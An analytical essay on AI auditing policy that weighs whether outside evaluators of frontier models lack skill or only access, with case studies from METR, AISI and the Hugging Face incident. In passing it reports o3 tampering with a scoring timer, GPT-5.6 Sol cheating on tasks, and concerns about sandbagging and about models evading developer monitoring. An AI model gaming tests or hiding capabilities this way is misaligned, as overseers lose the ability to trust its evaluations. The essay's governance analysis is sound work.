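All these cases come from tests that somebody decided to publish, so they are not a random sample of outside testers' work. Developers can influence what gets published. OpenAI reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and, METR notes, could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

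The Hugging Face investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A private firm that hopes for another contract has at least as much reason to avoid harsh criticism.

Uneven disclosure can also make outsiders look worse. AISI disclosed its own containment failure, while less open organizations may have had similar, undisclosed ones. It would be unreasonable to rate AISI below a firm that has never published an incident report.

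The bigger difficulty is that the outside testers in these cases are mostly a government institute, non-profits and a university team, while a developer covered by one of the state audit laws would hire its own auditor, quite possibly an accounting or security firm. Little of the published record concerns such firms. One exception is a 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, a private security firm. It found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in hacking tests (AISI), which suggests that at least one commercial firm understands elicitation well.

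None of the cases is a compliance audit of the kind those laws describe. The Hugging Face investigation comes closest, but AI specialists rather than accountants carried it out. A skeptic could therefore accept that AISI and METR are competent and still doubt the firms that would get most of the audit work.

A fairer test would give the same model, tools and time to a developer's own team, a government institute and several firms picked at random from California's register of auditors once it opens. If the organizers published every result, lawmakers could see how far the firms fell short of the developer's team, and whether the firms that did badly had the least experience testing models.

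## When lack of access looks like lack of skill

An outside tester who misses a dangerous ability may be bad at elicitation or may have had too little access, and her report can look the same either way.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, reports the results of hacking challenges that Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, gave to o3. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones, and the firm concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. That may well be right, but OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of attempts or the computing budget, so a reader can't tell whether a better tester, or the same tester with more attempts, would have got o3 to solve a hard challenge.

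### How to separate the two causes

Researchers can separate the effects of access and skill by varying one while holding the other fixed, and it is best to do this for both. Suppose an expert gets a model to complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks with restricted access and 70% with full access, while a novice gets 15% and 30%. The expert leads by 40 points with full access but by only 5 with restricted access. A developer that has only given outsiders restricted access therefore knows very little about their skill, because good and bad testers get almost the same results.

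A developer could check with little effort whether an outside auditor missed an ability through lack of skill. It could ask some of its own staff to test the same version of the model for the same number of days, with no extra information. If they also miss the ability, the auditor's skill was probably not the problem, but if they find it, the developer has evidence for its claim that the auditor lacks competence.

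The existing comparisons are less tidy. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra both with and without OpenAI's memory features, so the tester was the same, and the set-up made a large difference to the results. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which one team had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. That team found a hidden objective in the model. Another team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not. Access probably explains the difference, but the teams had different members, so skill or luck could account for part of it.

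Access isn't always what limits an evaluation. DeepSeek had published the weights of its V3 model, so METR didn't need the company's permission to study it. Yet METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that the testers performed "only basic elicitation" and could not say with confidence whether they had seen the model's full capabilities. METR may have chosen to spend its time on other models, so this doesn't show that it lacked skill. But someone still has to do the elicitation, even when a model's weights are public. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, lists access, hiring and the expertise needed for good elicitation as separate open questions.

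### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of o3 in April 2025 shows that a tester can get strong results and still be unable to vouch for a model's safety. According to OpenAI, METR spent 15 days testing earlier versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI shared some internal test results and helped METR interpret its own.

METR estimated that o3 had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, longer than it had projected from past trends. It also caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. On one task that asked for faster code for a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer so that its code appeared impossibly fast.

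Nonetheless, according to OpenAI's summary, METR thought that testing a finished model could support only limited safety assurances. One reason was sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides what it can do. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but the signs might have appeared only in the model's internal reasoning. METR also suggested testing models during development and allowing for known gaps in elicitation. An outsider can read a model's reasoning, or test the model during development, only if the developer grants access. Closing the gaps in elicitation also takes skill, but even a skilled tester can't do much of it in 15 days.

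METR has had deeper access since then:

| Date | Exercise | What developers provided |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Test of o3 | Earlier versions of the model and some internal results |
| February–March 2026 | Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI |
| June 2026 | Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the model |
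| July–August 2026 | Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts with raw reasoning, conversations with staff, and high usage limits |

Even with better access, METR could not get a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated. METR also worried that later models might appear better behaved because they had learned to evade the developer's monitoring. It wrote that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

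Nearly all of this access has depended on the developers' goodwill. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Hersey (2025) reported for the news service MLex in September that no rulebook required developers to share their models for evaluation.

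### Can more data or computing replace access?

If a developer won't open up its model, it could offer the tester more queries or computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues measured how well this works in their simulation with small neural networks as auditors, and got a different result in each of three tasks.

In one task the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors. The gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor who can collect enough answers doesn't need to know how the model produced them.

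In another task, the developer sometimes cheated by giving the auditor the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it rated a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. It did better only when it could see the model's raw score or hidden layers, the intermediate steps between the question and the answer.

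The third task was closer to an audit of a frontier model. The auditor had to spot lies told by four publicly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. These are the average scores, on the same scale:

| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
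|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Giving the auditor thirty times as many transcripts nearly made up for the missing hidden layer. The best result required both the extra transcripts and the hidden layer. Making the auditor 25 times larger never added more than 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

Further hidden layers added 0.01 or less each, which suggests that a developer could compromise by showing an auditor one layer and keeping the rest of the model secret. But the right compromise depends on the model. Mistral, one of the four, kept getting easier to audit as more layers became visible. For Mistral, extra transcripts could also make up for seeing no hidden layers.

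The researchers then tested the trained auditors on kinds of lies they had not seen before, such as a model pretending not to know something because the user had said he meant harm. With full access and all 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Extra transcripts usually made the auditors slightly worse at catching new kinds of lies, probably because they had learned the details of the old kind too well. For one kind of lie, deeper access also made them worse. An auditor with full access can therefore still miss a lie because it practiced on the wrong examples, and that failure is much closer to a lack of skill than a lack of access.

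Goyal and colleagues point out that a better-designed auditor might do more with the same resources. Their scores are a lower bound on what an auditor can achieve with a given level of access, so a developer can't use them to prove that an outsider with little access will fail.

### Contracts, terms of service and legal protection

Readers judge a tester's skill partly by the evidence in her report, so a contract that stops her from publishing her best evidence can make her look less capable.

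METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, with an informal understanding that OpenAI would review METR's post only for confidential material. Replying to a reader on METR's behalf, Sato listed what had been redacted from its earlier report on GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Without the redacted material, though, readers were less able to check this.

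In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so they had to paraphrase others. They were also limited to seven agreed questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI's own report covered events from before the attack to the days after it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A reader comparing the two reports could easily conclude that the outsiders had been less thorough.

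The four companies in METR's 2026 pilot accepted looser terms. They had no right to approve the final report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only to notify them. But until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment. It also says that its need for good relations with companies influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions.

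Testers without a contract use the public version of a model under the developer's terms of service, which typically forbid attempts to get around the safeguards, such as trying to get dangerous instructions out of the model. The developer may close a researcher's account before she finishes testing, and she may worry about being sued if she publishes.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers give such researchers a "safe harbor". Developers would promise not to sue testers or suspend their accounts if the testers act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, but a developer could screen out some impostors by asking researchers to register beforehand or get a university to vouch for them, though that would exclude some capable amateurs. A safe harbor also protects only the access a tester already has, so it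 would not let her see the model's raw reasoning or use a version without safeguards.

### The developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. A version without safeguards is risky even if it stays on the developer's computers, because someone who gets a tester's password could ask it for help with a pathogen. Raw reasoning is commercially valuable because a rival could train its own model to imitate it. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that people can extract training data or copy a model's abilities even through the ordinary customer interface.

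Sometimes a detail that looks harmless to an outsider is sensitive. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI redacted part of one agent's name and some figures related to the transcripts to protect its intellectual property. A reader who doesn't know what the missing details would reveal can't really judge whether the redactions were excessive.

METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures. It also takes its own precautions, and *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures address part of the security objection, although METR's description doesn't prove that they work.

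Deeper access also takes up the developer's staff time. OpenAI planned to host the Hugging Face investigators on site for two days but invited them back twice. OpenAI's staff had to collect data for them while still investigating the attack themselves. If five outside teams each needed one engineer's help for a month before a release, the developer would lose five months of an engineer's work at its busiest time.

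None of these reasons justifies every limit, though. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's premises, but a tester can go there, as the Hugging Face investigators did. Trade secrets justify removing a figure from a report, but not removing a conclusion about risk that doesn't depend on that figure. A two-week deadline is usually due more to the release date than to security, and a developer can increase a small computing budget by spending more.

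### The charge of circularity

Critics suspect developers of restricting outside testers' access and then citing the testers' meager findings as a reason not to require outside tests. To prove this of a particular developer, a critic would have to show that it limited a tester's access, that the test found little because of those limits, and that the developer then used those findings to argue against outside testing.

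In its two papers to the German government in 2025, Microsoft opposed better conditions for testers in the first and raised doubts about the validity of external tests in the second. It is awkward to hold both positions, but Microsoft didn't point to any outside test that had gone badly.

The Business Software Alliance combined similar arguments in its letter on SB 53, but it too was describing the state of the field, not the results of a restricted test.

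OpenAI clearly restricted access when it kept the Hugging Face investigators away from the main model, but it did not dismiss their work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that their assessment informed the company's own analysis. In the o3 system card, OpenAI relayed METR's call for more robust evaluations without using it as an argument against outside testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to examine frontier models before public release.

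So neither Microsoft's papers nor OpenAI's handling of METR's work is a case of one developer doing both. But the same effect can arise without anyone planning it. For example, a developer limits access for sound security reasons, and the tester honestly reports that she could establish very little. A trade association that has never dealt with either then tells lawmakers that the field is immature. All three have acted reasonably, yet the lawmakers come away with too low an opinion of the tester. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* says that outside auditing is often limited because private companies control most of the data and computing power it requires.

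Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring every evaluation report to list the access the tester requested, the access the developer granted, and the developer's reasons for refusing the rest. Goyal and colleagues mention a proposal for "audit cards", standard forms that would record the level and type of access in each audit. A lawmaker who heard that outside testers had found nothing could then check how long they had to test the model and whether its safeguards were on.

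## Whether the claims are self-serving

A developer saves money, time and possibly embarrassment if lawmakers believe that no outsider is competent to audit it. This makes the competence claim easy to call self-serving, a term that can mean that the developer gains if people believe the claim, that the developer does not believe it, or that it is false.

Imagine a sushi chef who tells the city council that its health inspectors know nothing about raw fish. If the council believes him, he escapes an inspection. He may still be sincere, because he once watched an inspector measure the temperature of the rice and ignore the tuna. He may even be right. His wish to avoid an inspection isn't evidence of what the inspectors know, but the council could find out by asking them a few questions about parasites.

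A developer's staff could sincerely believe that outside auditors are incompetent and still be wrong. They work all day with people who are good at elicitation, and may rarely see an outsider's best work. They may also like to think that their own skill is rare.

### How much weight a developer's word deserves

A motive gives listeners a reason to put less weight on what the speaker says. The following invented numbers show how large the effect can be.

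A lawmaker thinks competent auditors are as likely to exist as not. She expects a developer to say "no competent auditors exist" with probability 0.95 if this is true and 0.90 if it is false, since the statement helps the developer either way. When she hears it, her belief that it is true should rise only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

If the developer instead says that competent auditors exist, she learns much more. Assuming it always makes one claim or the other, it says this with probability 0.10 when such auditors exist and 0.05 when they don't. Her probability that they exist should rise from 50% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67%.

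The developer's complaint made her very slightly more confident that the auditors lacked competence. A critic who treats such complaints as proof that auditors are competent is therefore also mistaken.

The same complaint from many associations is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten associations made it independently, each with the same probabilities, her belief would rise to about 63%, but if all ten signed the same draft, it would count as one statement and her belief would be about 51%. The California associations often signed joint letters, and the phrase "virtually non-existent" appeared in letters on two different bills.

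This discount applies only to what she has to take on trust. If a developer publishes a comparison in which its own staff and four outside firms tested the same model for the same number of days, others can check the scores and repeat the test. The developer's motive then matters only in its choice of what to publish. It might have run five comparisons and released the one in which the outsiders did worst, so it should announce each comparison before running it.

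### Tobacco, takedowns and car emissions

Some critics rely on companies' past behavior, which is better evidence than motive. Nemitz and Oueslati write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that companies facing new rules "often default to knee-jerk reactions, proclaiming such rules as unfeasible", a strategy they call "Complain, then comply".

Their first example is Google, which initially claimed that it could not handle requests to delete personal information under the EU's right to erasure, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Their other example is the car industry, which has repeatedly protested that new emission targets went too far and met them shortly afterwards. They also predict that some AI developers will call any new rules too prescriptive while others call them too vague.

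Companies' past complaints can help a lawmaker judge a new one. If companies had called ten rules unworkable and later complied with nine of them, a lawmaker would have good reason to doubt the next complaint. But two examples don't show how often companies comply with rules they called unworkable. They leave out rules that lawmakers withdrew after complaints, so that nobody found out who was right, and rules that turned out to be as unworkable as the companies had said.

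Auditing also differs from both examples. Google could hire people to process requests, and carmakers could redesign their engines. A developer that needs an independent auditor depends on the skill of people it must not control. It can attract more of them by paying well, but it can't meet this need by building up the skill in-house. Nemitz and Oueslati do not discuss auditors in the article, which is about lobbying over the EU Code as a whole.

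Bommasani and colleagues describe much worse conduct. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. They also supported research organizations that would call for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive said. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

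Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims". They use this history to argue for checking companies' claims, not to accuse AI developers of lying about auditors. That accusation would require evidence like the tobacco companies' internal documents. An example would be a memo in which a developer's safety team praised an outside tester the same week its lobbyists told legislators no good testers existed.

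Calls for more research are hard to interpret without such documents, because both a company that wants to delay a law and an honest scientist in a young field will make them. Bommasani and colleagues themselves write that AI lacks a "rigorous science" of evaluation. Smoking research was further along when tobacco companies began to spread doubt. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Its researchers could count deaths without a cigarette company's permission, whereas outsiders usually need the developer's permission to find out what an unreleased AI model can do.

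### Testers of the developer's choosing

Developers' conduct may be better evidence of what they believe than their associations' letters are. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly given outside testers early access to models, and OpenAI has quoted the results in its system cards. Working with these testers takes engineers' time, which suggests that the companies find them useful, unless they only want to look open to scrutiny.

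Since at least 2023, Anthropic has supported outside auditing while asking that auditors be skilled. In a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration that June, Anthropic (2023) asked the government to empower third-party auditors who were technically literate and able to protect secrets. It wrote that "at least some auditors will need deep machine learning experience". This is close to the claim that outsiders lack hands-on knowledge, but Anthropic was describing the auditors it wanted, not opposing auditing. In a later statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic said that governments should facilitate the measurement of security risks, including by third-party evaluators.

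The company went further in 2026. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that earlier measures were "not enough", although they had "felt like all that was possible". He argued for stronger ones because the models were becoming more dangerous, and his main example was Mythos Preview's effect on cybersecurity. In 2024 Anthropic had wanted the state to hold back until harm had occurred, but its change of position therefore need not mean that it thinks better of auditors.

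In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators who would work inside the company. They would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to use independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the accord is one page long and doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

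These promises fit some versions of the competence claim better than others. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that only people who build frontier models can judge them, because Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator and METR doesn't build any. They are compatible with the claim that good testers are scarce, since a company can believe there are only a handful and still hire one. They are also compatible with the complaint that ordinary businesses can't tell good auditors from bad, because Anthropic is much better placed than a hospital to judge a tester's skill.

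The promises and the complaints also came largely from different organizations. Microsoft, whose German subsidiary made the clearest argument about a shortage, is not among the six companies that signed the accord. Most members of the Business Software Alliance don't train frontier models.

A less flattering explanation is that developers accept outside testing as long as they choose the tester, but this explains only some of the record. Under a voluntary arrangement, Anthropic decides whom to invite, what they may see and when they have to leave. But SB 1047, the SB 53 clause and Illinois's SB 315 all let the developer choose the auditor, so a wish to choose the tester can't be the whole reason for opposing them. These measures would have taken away the developer's freedom to set the scope of the audit or to have none.

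For the same reason, Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for SB 315 doesn't show that they would accept an auditor chosen by someone else. A bill that had a regulator assign the auditor would be a better test. Anthropic's proposals to license evaluators and pool their funding would make evaluators less dependent on the developer, but a developer could still choose among the licensed ones.

### Who controls the report

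The negotiations that followed the September promises were mostly about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

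According to Reuters' sources, the companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. A more skilled evaluator might increase that worry, because she would understand more of what she saw.

Anthropic did raise competence in its terms for new evaluator firms. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve their reports while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. A firm that is still learning may well misread a result, and Anthropic could point out the mistake in a comment. The right to approve reports would also let it block correct ones.

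One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also prevent an evaluator from comparing developers while inside both, and it would worsen any shortage of testers. If each of the six companies that signed the accord took in six evaluators, they would need 36 different people.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, including how tests can go wrong, and should own no shares in the company they evaluate. It also said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic thus accepts that outsiders know less, but expects access to fix much of the problem.

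Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

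METR is in the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, started in the lowest tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review.

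### Critics who think the chosen evaluators are too weak

Several people responded to Anthropic's plans with objections that developers and associations had made against mandates. In September, before the terms were public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

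"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He expected the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. He still preferred the arrangement to nothing, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called it the best news he had seen all week.

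Here the critics said there were too few outsiders, while the developer was relying on outsiders. The complaint about numbers can't be just an excuse developers make if people who want more scrutiny also make it. Krell may have his own interest, since security companies could win work if developers decide they need more outside testers.

Access can also influence evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have "very privileged access" and know that it "comes at a cost". Her point is about candor, since even a very skilled evaluator may soften a report to be invited back, and training would not prevent that.

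### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR's reports of November 5, 2026 show that a tester can contradict the developer that chose it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development.

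METR depends on developers for access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. The lawmaker in the earlier example should therefore give more weight to METR's criticism of a developer than to its praise.

However, other people cannot easily check METR's reasoning. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Other experts would especially want to see the redacted evidence because, as METR noted, much of it had several plausible interpretations.

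Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said the assessment had begun well before the plan for embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The redactions therefore don't show that Anthropic has broken its October terms.

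McCandlish's safety argument may be right, but Anthropic benefits if people accept it, and people can't judge it without seeing the redacted material. METR has seen the material, and the October terms allow it to say publicly when it thinks a redaction goes too far. If METR does so in later reports, or confirms that the redactions were justified, readers will have its assessment as well as Anthropic's.

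Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish one of METR's main findings is also hard to interpret. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But the company was planning to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors may have welcomed the estimate. The disagreement over the early warning threshold is better evidence that Anthropic tolerates unwelcome findings, since it is hard to see how the company gains from it.

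### Doubts among people who want audits

Some supporters of outside audits also say that AI auditing is immature. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a "nascent industry" in the same analysis that proposed mandatory audits under SB 53. Calling the industry mature would have made their proposal look stronger, so their admission deserves more weight than the same words from a trade association. The interface researchers and Brundage and colleagues made similar concessions in their own proposals for outside assessment.

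Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so it could benefit from a demand for expertise if it has that expertise, but could lose the work if Anthropic decides it doesn't.

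These statements support part of the competence claim. They suggest that the methods are immature and the industry is small, but not that existing testers are bad at their work. The people who made them mostly wanted to phase audits in or keep the first ones modest. Their evidence does little to support a developer that opposes mandates altogether.

Developers also disagree with one another. If the competence claim came only from a shared interest, they would probably all make it. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic supported a yearly audit in Illinois, while Microsoft wanted external assessment to remain optional in Europe. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign the EU Code. The text was not final until months later, so Meta cannot have based its decision on the final wording about evaluators.

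The disagreement could also reflect different commercial positions. A developer that already pays for outside tests loses little from a mandate and may gain if its rivals have to pay for them too, so praising auditors hardly goes against its interest. If the lawmaker thinks such a developer would praise auditors 50% of the time when they are competent and 40% of the time when they aren't, its praise should raise her confidence that they are competent from 50% to only about 56%.

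### What auditors and safety groups stand to gain

A mandate would also benefit many of its advocates by giving audit firms customers and making non-profit testers more influential. METR takes no payment from developers, but it uses the access and tokens they provide for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to KSL.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a September 2026 letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. All three would help evaluators do honest work, but would also give them more power over companies that could otherwise send them away.

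The lawmaker should treat an audit firm's praise of auditors much as she treated the developer's complaint. If the firm would say "competent auditors exist" with probability 0.95 when they do and 0.90 when they don't, her belief again rises to only about 51%.

Developers have more money at stake than testing bodies, but this alone is not a reason to discount their claims more heavily, because how far an interest changes what someone says need not depend on the sum. Reuters describes the developers as companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations, and no testing body comes close to that. Yet a developer might hardly notice the cost of a yearly audit, while a small firm that only audits AI companies might depend on the mandate for its survival.

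Nemitz and Oueslati also have backgrounds that make them better informed about regulation and likely to favor it. Nemitz was a director at the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, until he retired in 2025. Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a think tank, and co-wrote interface's proposal for compulsory third-party assessments three months before their article appeared.

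Support for outside assessment also comes from fewer independent sources than there are reports. Markus Anderljung co-wrote both the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Frontier AI Auditing*, served as a vice-chair for the EU Code, and reviewed the draft of the California report. Brundage reviewed the same draft, and Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Experts in a small field naturally work together, and their arguments may be right, but it would be a mistake for lawmakers to count these documents as separate opinions.
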